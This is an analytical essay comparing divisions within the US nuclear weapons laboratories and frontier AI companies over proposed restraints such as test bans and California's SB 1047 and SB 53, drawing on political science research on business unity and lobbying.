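# Divisions within industries as openings for restraint movements: nuclear weapons laboratories and AI companies

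## Weapons laboratories, AI companies and the restraints proposed for them

Campaigners and legislators have tried several times to limit a technology that an industry was already building. In the United States, supporters of arms control sought bans on nuclear testing from the 1950s onwards and, in the 1980s, a halt to the production of new nuclear weapons. In 2024 and 2025, California legislators passed safety rules for the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. In both cases, people inside the industry publicly disagreed with one another.

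A "restraint" is any rule or agreement that limits the building, testing or release of a technology, from a duty to disclose information to a complete halt. A "split" is a public disagreement within an industry over a particular restraint, whether among firms, laboratories, investors or staff. Campaigners often hope to gain from splits, since a politician who hears industry experts disagree may feel freer to vote for limits. The nuclear record can help show whether that hope was justified. The AI record is much shorter, and the more pressing question there is whether the divisions among companies will last.

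### The nuclear weapons industry

Los Alamos, in New Mexico, designed the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. In 1946 Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency, to oversee the laboratory and the factories that supplied it. The government owned the laboratories and production plants but hired contractors to run them, according to *Building the Bombs* (Loeber 2002), a history written at Sandia National Laboratories. The University of California managed Los Alamos. Sandia, in Albuquerque, began as a division of Los Alamos and became separate in 1949, after President Truman wrote to the president of the telephone company AT&T asking him to run it as a service to the nation. Los Alamos designed the nuclear and high-explosive core of each weapon, and Sandia engineered the rest, including the arming, fuzing and firing systems. AT&T ran Sandia without profit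 or fee, according to *Contracting in the national interest*, a study of the contract.

Industrial companies such as Monsanto, General Electric, Union Carbide and Bendix ran plants that made components. The armed services were the customer. Under an agreement of January 1953, which Loeber summarises, the AEC was responsible for the warhead and the Defense Department for the missile or rocket that carried it. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes much the same division today, with the Defense Department setting the military requirements and developing the missiles and aircraft. The arms manufacturers that built these therefore worked for the services. A ban on test explosions affected them far less than it affected the laboratories, whereas a halt to production would have affected both.

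According to the National Research Council's *Aligning the Governance Structure of the NNSA Laboratories* (2015), the government dissolved the civilian agency, the AEC, in 1974 and replaced it with a short-lived successor, which gave way to the Department of Energy in 1977. Since 1999 the National Nuclear Security Administration, a semi-autonomous body inside that department, has overseen the weapons work.

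### The founding of Livermore

A third laboratory, Livermore in California, opened in 1952. Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia together are the "weapons laboratories".

The usual account traces Livermore's origin to a quarrel between physicists. Edward Teller wanted a hydrogen bomb, which fuses light nuclei and can be far more powerful than a fission bomb. He thought the leaders of Los Alamos, especially its wartime director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, were lukewarm about it. According to Loeber, Teller campaigned for a second laboratory, and AEC chairman Gordon Dean resisted for nine months but gave way once Teller began lobbying the Air Force to take on the work.

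Meade (2018), in *Norris Bradbury and Edward Teller*, puts more weight on Teller's dispute with Bradbury, who directed Los Alamos after the war. Bradbury asked Teller to stay and lead the theoretical work. According to Bradbury, Teller declined because Bradbury would not agree to twelve fission tests a year or abandon fission weapons for the hydrogen bomb. Bradbury thought the existing fission bombs were so bulky and inefficient that improving them had to come first. This is only Bradbury's side of the dispute, from a letter he wrote to a senator in 1954 while defending Los Alamos against published charges of neglect.

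Another, more mundane cause was that a site and staff were already available. Hacker (1993), in *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore*, judges the traditional account partisan and incomplete, though not exactly wrong. Ernest Lawrence, who led the University of California's Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, had already obtained a disused naval air station at Livermore for a giant particle accelerator. The accelerator never ran free of trouble and the AEC cancelled the programme in 1952, but the site remained. Lawrence also had a group of young physicists who had measured a thermonuclear reaction during a Pacific test in 1951. A second laboratory, which had looked like an expensive new institution, could now start as a branch of an existing one, and both Oppenheimer and Dean later testified that this helped to change their minds.

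Hacker's documents also show that Livermore did not begin as a full rival to Los Alamos. The AEC first asked for instrumentation and component tests, and the early plan was mainly for Livermore to support the older laboratory. It opened with 123 employees. Later official accounts, including the National Research Council's, give competition with Los Alamos as a founding purpose, and competition did develop. Livermore's first designs, tested in 1953, performed so badly that one explosion only bent the steel tower it should have vaporised. Los Alamos scientists teased their colleagues by asking to borrow the tower, according to Loeber, and one of them joked that the strictest level of secrecy, above "top secret", was "hide from Livermore".

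The younger laboratory recovered, and formal design contests between the two became routine. According to the National Academies, a separate branch of Sandia supported each laboratory. *Warhead politics*, an MIT thesis on this system, observes that the laboratories approached weapons development differently although their missions were practically identical.

The laboratories competed over whose designs the services would adopt. Both proved their designs by exploding them, so a test ban threatened both, and none of this amounts to a split over a restraint. In 1949 Oppenheimer and Dean's predecessor, David Lilienthal, opposed building the hydrogen bomb at all, but that debate does not qualify as a split either, because it took place largely in secret.

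### Three nuclear restraints

The proposals that matter for the comparison are these:

- The limited test ban of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground.
- The comprehensive test ban would prohibit all nuclear test explosions. American diplomats negotiated over it under President Carter, and the United States signed a treaty in 1996 but has not ratified it.
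- The freeze was an American campaign of the 1980s for a mutual US-Soviet halt to the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. The House of Representatives passed a resolution in its favour and the Senate blocked it.

*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces how negotiators pursued a complete ban from 1958, failed to agree with the Soviet Union on inspections, and settled for a partial one. The limited treaty reduced fallout but made underground testing routine, so the laboratories could continue to develop weapons. The United States stopped test explosions only in 1992, when it began a voluntary moratorium.

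### The AI industry and two California bills

"Frontier developers" are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws usually identify them by how much computing power they use in training, and sometimes also by revenue. The best-known American examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They depend on chip companies, above all Nvidia, and on cloud companies that rent out data centres, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Google does all three, training frontier models, designing its own chips and selling cloud computing. Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI, and Amazon in Anthropic.

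Venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz invest in start-ups, many of which build products on other companies' models. These investors may object to a rule for frontier developers because it could harm those start-ups. Trade associations lobby on behalf of many companies. A member can let its association oppose a rule while staying silent itself, so an association's letter does not reliably show what any one company thinks.

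California matters because so much of the industry is there. Governor Gavin Newsom put the number at 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies in the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). Two bills by the state senator Scott Wiener supply the main AI cases:

- SB 1047 would have required developers of large models to prepare safety plans and to be able to shut their models down, with possible liability for harm, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.
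- SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

The two bills differed in whom they covered as well as in severity. The veto message described SB 1047 as covering providers of computing power as well as developers, which gave cloud companies a direct stake in the bill. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* describes SB 53 as placing duties on large developers.

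### Four kinds of split

Some splits are between organisations, as when one company endorses a bill that another opposes. Crouse's (2024) *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* notes that SB 1047 drew both support and criticism from the AI industry, and Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* lists the Chamber of Commerce among the groups that urged a veto. The chief executives of two smaller AI companies, Elicit and Scorecard, appear among the supporters of SB 53 in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. The release collects only praise, so it shows that the bill had some support in the industry but not how much. An organisation's endorsement carries its full authority, but the executives who gave it can withdraw it.

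Management and staff can also disagree. Engineers who sign a petition against their employer's position know the technology firsthand, but they do not commit the company to anything, and they may risk their careers.

A third possibility is a dispute between a firm and its investors. An AI developer may accept a rule while funds that own part of it, or part of its competitors, lobby against it. The weapons laboratories had almost no equivalent, because the government owned them and AT&T made no profit from running Sandia. The nuclear industry's shareholders owned the manufacturers, not the laboratories.

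Finally, current insiders may disagree with former ones. People who have left can usually speak more freely, although their knowledge becomes outdated. They do not always argue for restraint. Teller was a former director of Livermore by 1963, when, as Burr and Montford recount, he attacked the limited test ban treaty. The same person can also move between the two groups over a career, so the relevant position is the one they held when they spoke.

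### Tests for leverage and durability

A split within an industry gave "leverage" if supporters of the restraint used the split, the decision then moved in their favor, and the decision probably would not have moved that way if the industry had been united.

Suppose that a state senate is considering a bill to make delivery-drone companies publish their crash records. Five of the six companies in the state oppose it, but the sixth, Corvid, writes a letter in support. The sponsor reads the letter aloud in committee, the bill passes by a single vote, and a senator who had promised to vote against it says that Corvid changed her mind. The split among the companies provided leverage, because the bill would have failed without her vote. If the sponsor already had a comfortable majority before the letter arrived, the split was real but made no difference. If the senate rejects the bill, the split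 provided no leverage over that decision, however often the sponsor quoted Corvid.

The last part of the test is the hardest to satisfy, because nobody can rerun a vote with the industry united. Vote counts from before and after a split became public can help, as can changes between drafts and the accounts of the people who decided. However, politicians have their own reasons for naming one influence and leaving out another.

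A firm's dissenting position is "durable" if it survives a stricter proposal, a change in the firm's finances and a change in the political climate. For Corvid, the stricter proposal might be a bill requiring an independent inspector to approve each new drone before it flies. The financial change might be a large investment from a retailer that wants faster delivery, and the political change might be the election of a governor who promised to cut regulation. If Corvid still supports restraint after all three, its dissent is durable. If it backs disclosure but fights inspection, its dissent is not durable, though its first letter may have been sincere. If no stricter bill has appeared, it is too early to tell, even if Corvid has held its position through a quiet year.

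### State scientists and private competitors

The nuclear splits were mainly among scientists paid by the state, while the AI splits are mainly among competing private firms. The laboratories also competed for work, and AI companies have dissenting employees, but the difference still affects how much an observer can learn from a given act of dissent.

Laboratory scientists and AI companies that support restraints differ partly in their motives. A laboratory scientist who favoured a test ban was arguing against work that his own institution depended on. An AI company that favours a disclosure rule may lose very little by it, particularly if it already publishes the information and its competitors do not. Senator Scott Wiener's office presented SB 53 as turning voluntary commitments into law to create "a level playing field". Support based on commercial advantage still has value to campaigners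 and may even hold steady for a time, but it could disappear when the advantage does.

The two industries also differ in the penalties for supporting restraint. Weapons scientists needed government security clearances to work on secret projects. In 1953 a former congressional staff member alleged that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent and that he had obstructed the hydrogen bomb. The AEC withdrew his clearance in 1954 after a security hearing. In a statement that Meade quotes, it maintained that it had given no weight to his opinions on whether to build the bomb, but scientists watching the case still had reason to be cautious. Sandia National Laboratories claims in *Sandia’s Government Owned/Contractor Operated heritage* that contractors' scientists are "largely insulated from political pressures", but it has an interest in defending the contractor model. Oppenheimer's case does not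 settle the matter, because he was by then a government adviser and no longer a laboratory employee. The head of an AI company who endorses a state bill mainly risks losing the goodwill of investors, customers and politicians.

The decision-makers also had different relationships with the industry. The US government paid for the weapons, owned the laboratories and negotiated the limits, but it needed Soviet agreement for any treaty. A test ban could fail over inspections in Siberia whatever American physicists thought, so it is difficult to credit or blame a split among them for the result. California's governor could sign or veto a bill without a foreign partner, but he had to weigh the wishes of companies that the state does not own and would like to keep.

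## Theory: how a divided industry might help a campaign, and how it might not

Campaigners who welcome a split usually assume that a united industry is hard to beat. Robert Dahl argued similarly in 1958 that a group needs both resources and unity to be powerful, and the idea has since become a staple of political thought, according to *Power without Efficacy* (Mizruchi, 2007). The builders of nuclear weapons and AI models have rarely lacked resources, so their opponents have had good reason to look for disunity. Whether disunity helps those opponents depends on why an insider dissents and what the dissent changes for politicians and lobbyists.

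### Divided elites and outside campaigners

Sociologists developed political opportunity theory to explain why protest movements grow and succeed at some times and not at others. Its central claim is that a movement depends on its political surroundings as well as on its own members, money and anger. Doug McAdam gave an early version in *Political Process and the Development of Black Insurgency* (1982), a study of the civil rights movement, and Sidney Tarrow generalised the approach in *Power in Movement* (1994). Their lists of political openings from the 1990s differ in detail, but both include influential allies and divisions among elites.

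In theory, when powerful people disagree, those losing the argument inside an industry may look for support outside it. They can offer campaigners technical knowledge, access to officials and a reputation for seriousness, which are hard for outsiders to acquire. Campaigners can offer public support in return, even if the two groups want different things.

David Meyer applied this theory to nuclear weapons. In *Peace Protest and Policy*, he observes that American nuclear policy was fairly stable over four decades, while protest against it rose and fell dramatically. Small groups objected throughout, but their concern only occasionally spread to the wider public (Meyer 1993, *Protest Cycles and Political Process*). His book on the freeze, *A Winter of Discontent* (1990), connects the surge of protest in the early 1980s to the Reagan administration's harder line. The administration shut many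 supporters of arms control out of policymaking, and some of them then lent their credibility to the movement. On this account, moderates became useful allies partly because they had lost influence inside the government.

The theory is better at explaining why people mobilise than why laws change, and its key term, "opportunity", has no settled definition. Goldstone (2004) describes a debate over whether opportunities are structural or perceived, and whether they lie in the state alone or also in elites, counter-movements and the public. If every helpful circumstance counts as an opportunity, the theory can explain any success after the event. To test it fairly, researchers have to identify the split beforehand and name the decision it should have affected.

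Most of this work treats the state as the movement's target. Schurman (2004), in *Fighting "frankenfoods"*, extended the approach to industries, using the campaign against genetically modified food in Western Europe as a case. She argues that an industry's economic, organisational and cultural features can make it easier or harder for activists to change what companies do. Activists especially need such openings because they have no formal access to places like company boards, as *From Streets to Suites* points out in a study of German drug firms.

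European supermarkets banned genetically modified food from their shelves against the wishes of biotechnology firms and North American exporters, according to Falkner (2009), in *Business and Global Climate Governance*. Retailers offered campaigners an opening because they have brands to protect and can often change suppliers, whereas a company that sells modified seed depends on that product. Campaigners had no such opening with the nuclear weapons laboratories, because the laboratories served the military rather than shoppers.

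### Conflict between businesses

Falkner develops a more general theory of business conflict. He accepts that business has a privileged position in politics because governments depend on private investment, but he argues that it doesn't usually act as a bloc. Regulations rarely cost every company the same amount, so splits can open between international and domestic firms, technological leaders and laggards, or companies at different points in a supply chain. These differences stay dormant until firms notice them and build a political strategy around them, and companies often try to keep their disagreements small.

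This theory fits AI companies, which compete for customers, better than it fits the state-owned weapons laboratories. A weapons scientist who supported a ban probably did so because of political opportunity, professional judgement or conscience, and only rarely for commercial advantage.

In *Oppose, Support, or Hedge?*, Meckling (2015) argues that a firm's public position depends both on how a policy would affect it and on how much pressure for regulation it perceives. A firm that a policy would hurt opposes it when the pressure is low. When the pressure is high, the same firm hedges, typically by backing a moderate measure in the hope of avoiding a costlier one. A firm that would benefit supports the policy when the pressure is high and tends not to get involved when it is low. Meckling developed the model using the case of the European Union's carbon trading scheme.

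Drahos (2025), in *Breaking ranks*, adds that a firm may oppose a rule it wants, so an industry can look more united than it is. He conducted 71 confidential interviews about American regulation of methane, a greenhouse gas that leaks from oil and gas equipment. A few companies privately favoured federal rules under President Obama but did not say so publicly, partly because they wanted to keep their influence in the industry's trade associations. One executive recalled that "we also wanted to be a team player too."

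### How a split could help

A split within an industry may protect a wavering politician from blame. A senator might want to vote for a test ban but be unable to judge whether existing weapons would remain reliable without tests. If every weapons designer she hears from warns against the ban, she risks being blamed for supporting it if anything later goes wrong. Once a respected designer testifies that the weapons would be safe, she can cite him, and her critics have to dispute an expert's judgment instead of hers.

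A senator who dislikes the ban can cite an expert too. A split helps restraint most when the industry had looked united against it, because only then does the split give politicians expert cover they lacked. If most scientists already favour a limit, a prominent dissenter may do more to help its opponents. Expert cover also doesn't help win over a politician whose objection is not technical.

A dissenting company can also rebut the claim that a rule is unworkable. Companies know their own costs much better than legislators do, and a campaigner will struggle to prove that compliance is cheap. A competitor that already complies can help prove it. Falkner credits the oil companies and insurers that broke with the fossil fuel lobby in the 1990s with ending the claim that deep cuts in emissions were economically and technologically impossible.

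Even so, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 in July 1997 against any climate treaty that spared developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. The rebuttal had removed one objection, but others remained. Such a rebuttal also covers only what the dissenting company has done. A developer that publishes its safety tests has shown that publishing them is feasible, but not that it could survive a ban on new models.

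Insiders can also help a campaign by supplying information privately. Employees may leak documents, or a company may volunteer its cost figures to the officials drafting a rule, who can then write it more precisely and recognise exaggerated objections. Some of the oil companies in Drahos's study expressed their support to regulators but said nothing publicly, and this kind of help will not appear in a record of public splits. Secrecy made it much harder for weapons scientists to help in this way, because they could not lawfully hand over the classified data behind a conclusion, even when they could vouch for it.

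Finally, a split may weaken the industry's joint lobbying. A trade association whose members disagree has to stay silent, take a vague position or risk losing members. Some investors in Drahos's study set out to "split the industry" over methane because they thought a divided industry would be less able to resist regulation. An executive told him that the later dispute "almost broke up" the American Petroleum Institute, the main oil and gas association. In that case, the campaign helped cause the split rather than just exploiting it.

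It is less clear how much a weaker lobby matters. The political scientist Mark Smith found that American business often lost on the issues where it was most united, and Mizruchi doubts that unity and power always go together. By the early 2000s, he writes, the American corporate elite could hardly agree on anything, yet its individual members were more powerful than at any time since the 1920s. A single rich company may be able to stop a bill without help from its competitors.

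Some business influence does not require lobbying. Hacker and Pierson (2002), in *Business Power and Social Policy*, distinguish "instrumental" power, which includes lobbying and campaign contributions, from "structural" power, which comes from a firm's freedom to invest elsewhere. They argue that structural power is greatest over American state governments, because a company can move to another state more easily than to another country. A governor who fears that companies will leave may hesitate over a bill even if their lobbyists disagree about it. That fear should ease somewhat if other companies would gain from the bill, because the threat to investment is then less clear.

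### How a split could mislead campaigners

A company may support a rule because the rule hurts its competitors. In "Raising Rivals' Costs" (1983), Steven Salop and David Scheffman argue that a firm can profit from a measure that raises its own costs if the measure raises its rivals' costs enough. The rivals have to charge more or produce less, so the firm can sell more or raise its own price. Unlike a price war, this strategy does not require the firm to sell at a loss, and it can work even if the rivals stay in business.

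*Enemy of My Enemy* applies a similar model to climate regulation and finds that firms with low adjustment costs may prefer regulation because it shifts market share towards them. This motive is hard to establish in a real case. Executives told Drahos that the largest oil companies supported methane rules as a way of "culling the herd" of smaller competitors. Interviewees at companies that supported the rules denied it. Each group had a reason to say what it did, and Drahos found ample evidence that the large companies were more worried about the reputation of natural gas.

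A company's commercial motive is most likely to cause trouble when legislators draft the rule. The company gains most from requirements that are expensive for its rivals, and those may not be the ones that reduce the danger.

Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked in federal regulatory agencies, described a related alliance in "Bootleggers and Baptists" (1983). Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because the bans closed their legal competitors for a day. A politician could please both groups while speaking only about morality. The Baptists got the law they wanted, but the bootleggers had no interest in making people drink less and would have had good reason to resist a serious effort to stop illegal sales.

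Another risk is that a company may support a mild rule to head off a strict one. Once the mild rule passes, legislators may feel they have dealt with the problem, and the public may lose interest. A campaign could therefore welcome the company's support as progress when it has made the campaign's larger aim harder to achieve.

But a mild rule sometimes makes a strict one easier to pass. Many oil executives feared this. One described the first methane rule to Drahos as "the camel's nose under the tent", since it would lead to regulation of a much larger stock of older equipment. Falkner notes that the fossil fuel lobby kept binding targets out of the 1992 climate convention, but the convention still set a precedent for later commitments. Meckling argues in *Home State Effect* that regulation can also change firms' preferences about national policy when states force them to absorb its costs.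 We cannot tell from theory alone whether a first rule will exhaust the demand for restraint or reduce the resistance to it.

### An example with two firms

Suppose Firm A and Firm B sell the same risky technology, and a legislature proposes a rule requiring them to test their products and publish the results. Firm A already does most of this and would pay 20 to comply, while Firm B would pay 100. Firm B would have to raise its prices, and customers worth 50 in profit would move to Firm A.

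If the rule were instead a halt on building new products, Firm A's testing programme would not help it, because it could not sell what it was not allowed to build. Each firm would lose 500, and no customers would move between them.

| Proposal | Direct cost to A | Direct cost to B | Profit moving from B to A | Net result for A | Net result for B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Testing and disclosure rule | 20 | 100 | 50 | +30 | −150 |
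| Halt | 500 | 500 | 0 | −500 | −500 |

If both firms care only about profit, A will support the rule and B will oppose it, but both will oppose the halt, and A will have as much reason as B to pay for a campaign against it. The firms split over the rule because its costs to them differed, and the halt removes that difference. Drahos expects the same pattern in climate policy. The methane rules were fairly cheap for large companies, and he predicts united opposition where a policy imposes heavy costs.

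Firm A might support the rule even if it gained no customers. Suppose it thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a halt if the legislature does nothing and a 2 per cent chance if the legislature passes the rule. Its expected loss from a halt then falls from 50 to 10, so it saves 40 by accepting a rule that costs 20. Firm B would also save 40, but it would still oppose the rule because compliance costs it 100.

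If the threat of a halt grows, B may change sides. Suppose the chance of a halt is 30 per cent without the rule and 5 per cent with it. The rule now reduces each firm's expected loss by 125, which is more than B's compliance cost. Both firms therefore support the rule and the split disappears, although neither would have chosen to be regulated.

We would expect leaders who are sincerely concerned about risk to behave differently. Suppose Firm A's leaders believe the technology could cause a catastrophe and would give up as much as 600 for a halt that binds both firms. They would support the halt even though it would cost them 500. If they cared enough about the tests, they would also support a disclosure rule that cost A 100 and B only 20. A firm interested only in profit would oppose both measures, unless it was trying to avoid something more costly.

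It is harder to infer insincerity from opposition. The leaders of Firm A might be sincerely worried but willing to give up only 300, or they might believe that a halt would hand the technology to a more reckless firm abroad. Support for a rule that would cost a firm little, such as Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53, also reveals little about motive, since a sincere firm and a calculating one would both offer it. A firm reveals more when it supports a measure that would cost it a lot and help its competitors.

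### When a stated position is strategic

Hacker and Pierson warn that a firm's public position may reflect what it thinks it can get rather than what it wants. They call such a position "induced" or "strategic". A researcher who mistakes it for a real preference will misjudge the firm's influence.

Suppose policies range from 0 (no regulation) to 10 (a complete halt), and Firm B wants 0. A public outcry has left only 6 and 8 under serious consideration. Firm B endorses 6, and the legislature passes it. Someone who compared the endorsement with the law would conclude that B had won, although 6 is far from what it wanted. If the only options had been 1 and 2 and the legislature had chosen 2, B would appear to have lost, even though something had kept every strict option off the agenda. In both cases, most of the influence came before the final vote.

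Hacker and Pierson's main historical example is the Social Security Act of 1935, which created national old-age insurance and led to unemployment insurance in the states. Some prominent business leaders supported it, and a few sat on an official advisory council, so several historians have given business much of the credit. But Marion Folsom, an Eastman Kodak executive who served on the council, estimated that only about five per cent of employers wanted anything like it. He urged employers to accept that legislation was inevitable.

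Private remarks suggest that some of the support was reluctant. In October 1934 Robert Lund, the chairman of the National Association of Manufacturers, told a group of employers that he thought the members of a business council advising the government almost unanimously opposed unemployment insurance. But he said they were inclined to "support something which they themselves don't believe in" in the hope of making the law more bearable.

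They had little success with the details. Employers on the advisory council asked for a different method of funding unemployment insurance and for workers to contribute to it, and the administration rejected both requests. A separate group of firms sought an exemption from old-age insurance for companies with their own pension plans. The Senate agreed, but dropped the exemption after President Roosevelt and House negotiators opposed it. Hacker and Pierson allow that southern employers gained important concessions through their representatives in Congress, but they see most other employers' support for the Act as a sign of weakness.

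Peter Swenson argues instead that reformers designed the Social Security Act so that employers would come to accept it, which would mean that business had influence even without successful lobbying. Hacker and Pierson find little evidence that the reformers had this aim. They also point out that employers' later acceptance has other explanations. In a 1939 *Fortune* survey of business executives, only 17.3 per cent wanted to repeal Social Security, but by then companies had begun to adapt to the law, and many saw little prospect of overturning it.

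A law can therefore create the business support that later seems to explain why it passed. To avoid mistaking such support for a cause, Hacker and Pierson recommend establishing what businesses wanted before a proposal was under discussion and following their positions as political conditions change. If a company endorses a bill that then passes, the endorsement may have won votes, or the company may have seen that the bill was going to pass and decided to be on the winning side.

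## Studies of other industries: legislative records and companies that broke ranks

In theory, a split in an industry can help campaigners by making it politically safer for politicians to regulate, or it can mislead campaigners into accepting a weak rule that one company wanted anyway. Political scientists have studied large numbers of legislative decisions to compare how business fares when it is united and when it is divided. Their work is mainly about leverage. Better evidence on durability comes from individual companies that broke with their industries and whose later conduct is on record.

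### How united business fares in Congress

In *American Business and Political Power*, Smith (2000) tested the common belief that large companies are most powerful when they lobby as a bloc. He used the positions of the US Chamber of Commerce to identify bills that united business across decades of postwar lawmaking. The Chamber's members come from many industries, so it has good reason to stay out of disputes between them, and Smith could treat a bill as uniting business if the Chamber took a side on it. He then compared what happened to these bills with public opinion and election results.

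He found that united business usually lost unless the public was on its side. The issues that unite companies, such as tax rates, air pollution and product liability, also attract the most media attention. Voters learn where their representatives stand and can punish them at the next election, so politicians facing a united business lobby become more responsive to the public. Wilson's (2001) review summarises the book's argument that business is more likely to win when it is less cohesive. Many of the issues on which companies are less united are technical, and business meets no serious opposition on them.

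If unity doesn't help businesses win legislative votes, campaigners for restraint may not win votes by splitting an industry, and their effort might be better spent on public opinion.

Splitting an industry could still be useful despite Smith's pattern. Hart (2003) cites Smith's finding that unifying issues are rare and adds that most issues concern a few firms or even a single one. A tax provision for one manufacturer, for example, neither unites nor divides business, because other companies have no reason to care. Comparing united business with less cohesive business therefore partly means comparing famous issues with obscure ones. The invented figures below show how this could hide a real benefit of splitting an industry.

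| Type of issue | Business wins when united | Business wins when not united |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prominent | 6 of 15 (40%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| Obscure | 4 of 5 (80%) | 60 of 75 (80%) |
| All issues | 10 of 20 (50%) | 61 of 80 (76%) |

In this example, business does much better when divided than when united if all issues are combined. But it does worse when divided on prominent issues, which are the ones a public campaign would be fighting over. To find out whether real legislatures behave this way, a researcher would have to compare how business does when divided and when united on issues of similar prominence.

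Wilson praises Smith's care in defining and measuring unity but thinks he relies too heavily on some of his statistics. Smith rejects the theory that politicians must give in to business to protect investment, largely because he found no sign that they ignored public opinion more in economic downturns. Wilson thinks this argument is risky because public opinion and pro-business policy are so hard to measure that a study could easily miss a relationship between them. He has a similar worry about Smith's claim that business-funded think tanks shifted public opinion through the media, since the two could have moved together for other reasons. Wilson doesn't direct either criticism at Smith's finding about unity, although that finding also relies on measures of opinion and policy.

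A further difficulty is the use of official positions as evidence of what businesses thought. *Misrepresented Interests* (Swenson 2018) argues that scholars have been too quick to infer businesses' views from the statements of their national organisations. Its main case is Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans that Congress created in 1965. Swenson finds enormous division behind the official opposition, with a great deal of support from large corporations, and argues that this support was sincere because the programme would benefit them financially. David Broockman has argued the opposite, reading some of the same evidence differently. If Swenson is right, business was divided during some of the defeats it is thought to have suffered while united.

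### Money, allies and the advantage of existing policy

Smith's study does not show how much a campaign gains when a rich company changes sides. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) followed 98 issues in Washington and found that resources explained less than five per cent of the difference between successful and unsuccessful lobbying. Sixty per cent of the campaigns failed to change policy at all.

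*Advocates and Interest Representation in Policy Debates* (Hojnacki, Marchetti and colleagues, 2010) describes how the project chose its issues. The researchers picked organisations at random from the 1996 register of lobbyists and asked each about the most recent issue it had worked on. They interviewed more than 300 people between 1999 and 2002, then followed the issues for four years to see who got what they wanted. This method avoids the common practice of studying only well-known disputes, although issues with many lobbyists were more likely to be sampled.

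They grouped everyone who wanted the same outcome into a "side", whether or not the members cooperated. They counted 214 sides, typically two per issue, and the median side had eight major participants, including public officials. Under this definition, a company that endorses a safety bill joins the campaigners' side, even if it never speaks to them. It is then one participant among several, and the weak effect of resources suggests that its money alone wouldn't change the result.

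Existing policy proved very hard to change. According to a Cato Institute review of the book, groups that defended it often didn't need to mobilise against a challenge. Campaigners for a new restraint are almost always trying to change existing policy, so they may fail even when the industry is split. Once a restraint is law, they have the advantage, and companies that want to repeal it have to make the case for change.

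Very large organisations may be an exception to the finding about resources. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) argues that the biggest lobbying organisations generally get their way, and that a broad sample hides this because it includes many smaller groups. If so, a campaign could win over several smaller companies and still lose to a very large one. Unity may also matter more when officials write detailed regulations than when legislators vote on well-known bills. LSE's *When the business community unites as a lobbying force* says the ability to build coalitions is key to business success in influencing regulatory policies.

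### Whether the corporate elite has fractured

If American business has become divided, splits over a particular technology should be common and fairly easy to find. Mizruchi (2020) argues in *Large Corporations Contributed to Our Political Polarization* that corporate leaders once supported moderate, bipartisan solutions but no longer provide that leadership. He made the full case in a 2013 book. In the decades after the Second World War, an active federal government and strong unions gave executives reasons to cooperate, and the boards of the big commercial banks brought together leaders from different industries. Those pressures faded in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because business had defeated the unions and limited the state, and executives turned to the interests of their own firms.

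In *Is the Corporate Elite Fractured, or Is There Continuing Corporate Dominance?*, Domhoff (2015) disputes both parts of this history. He argues that companies never made peace with the unions, and that corporate-funded foundations, think tanks and policy groups did more than the banks to produce agreement. Corporate leaders still divide into moderate conservatives and ultraconservatives, but in his view they remain united on their major goals, such as lower taxes and weaker unions.

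If Mizruchi is right, a company that supports restraint is behaving normally for an elite that no longer acts together, and its dissent might last. On Domhoff's account, the dissent should end when a proposal threatens something that all large companies value.

Domhoff's best illustration is the moderate executives, including the head of General Electric, who suggested the first National Labor Board in 1933, when workers were organising in large numbers. Many of their companies had schemes that let employees confer with management without an independent union, so the executives thought they had little to fear. Senator Robert Wagner then proposed a law under which a union that won a majority vote would represent the whole workforce. This threatened the company schemes, and the moderates joined the opposition. Their support for labour regulation was not durable by the definition used here,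 because it ended when a stricter law was first proposed.

Congress passed the National Labor Relations Act in 1935 despite a massive corporate campaign against it, because liberals and unions had a large majority and Southern Democrats chose not to block the bill after its sponsors excluded farm and domestic workers. The restraint succeeded without a split in business, as we would expect from Smith's theory when the public supports a restraint.

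Domhoff's evidence is less helpful for judging whether unity causes success. He cites the decline of the unions, rising inequality and corporate policy victories as signs that the elite is both unified and powerful. A divided elite whose members each lobbied effectively might have achieved the same results. *The Political Mobilization of Firms and Industries* (Walker and Rea, 2014) discusses the limits of studying business unity without looking directly at processes and outcomes. Both can be examined more closely in the histories of particular defections.

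### DuPont and the ozone layer, 1986 to 1988

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, non-flammable chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosol cans, foams and cleaning fluids. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs were drifting into the upper atmosphere and destroying ozone, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed that they endangered health. But when American regulators considered new limits in 1980, DuPont and other CFC producers and users formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to oppose the limits.

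The Alliance changed course in September 1986 and accepted international limits on the growth of production. DuPont also backed worldwide limits. British scientists had reported the Antarctic ozone hole the year before, and American producers faced the prospect of domestic rules that their European competitors would escape, whereas a treaty would bind them all. DuPont also stood to gain from selling substitutes, which cost more than CFCs and were unlikely to sell while CFCs remained legal. European producers suspected that this was the real motive. CFCs made up only about two per cent of DuPont's sales, so the company could afford to give them up.

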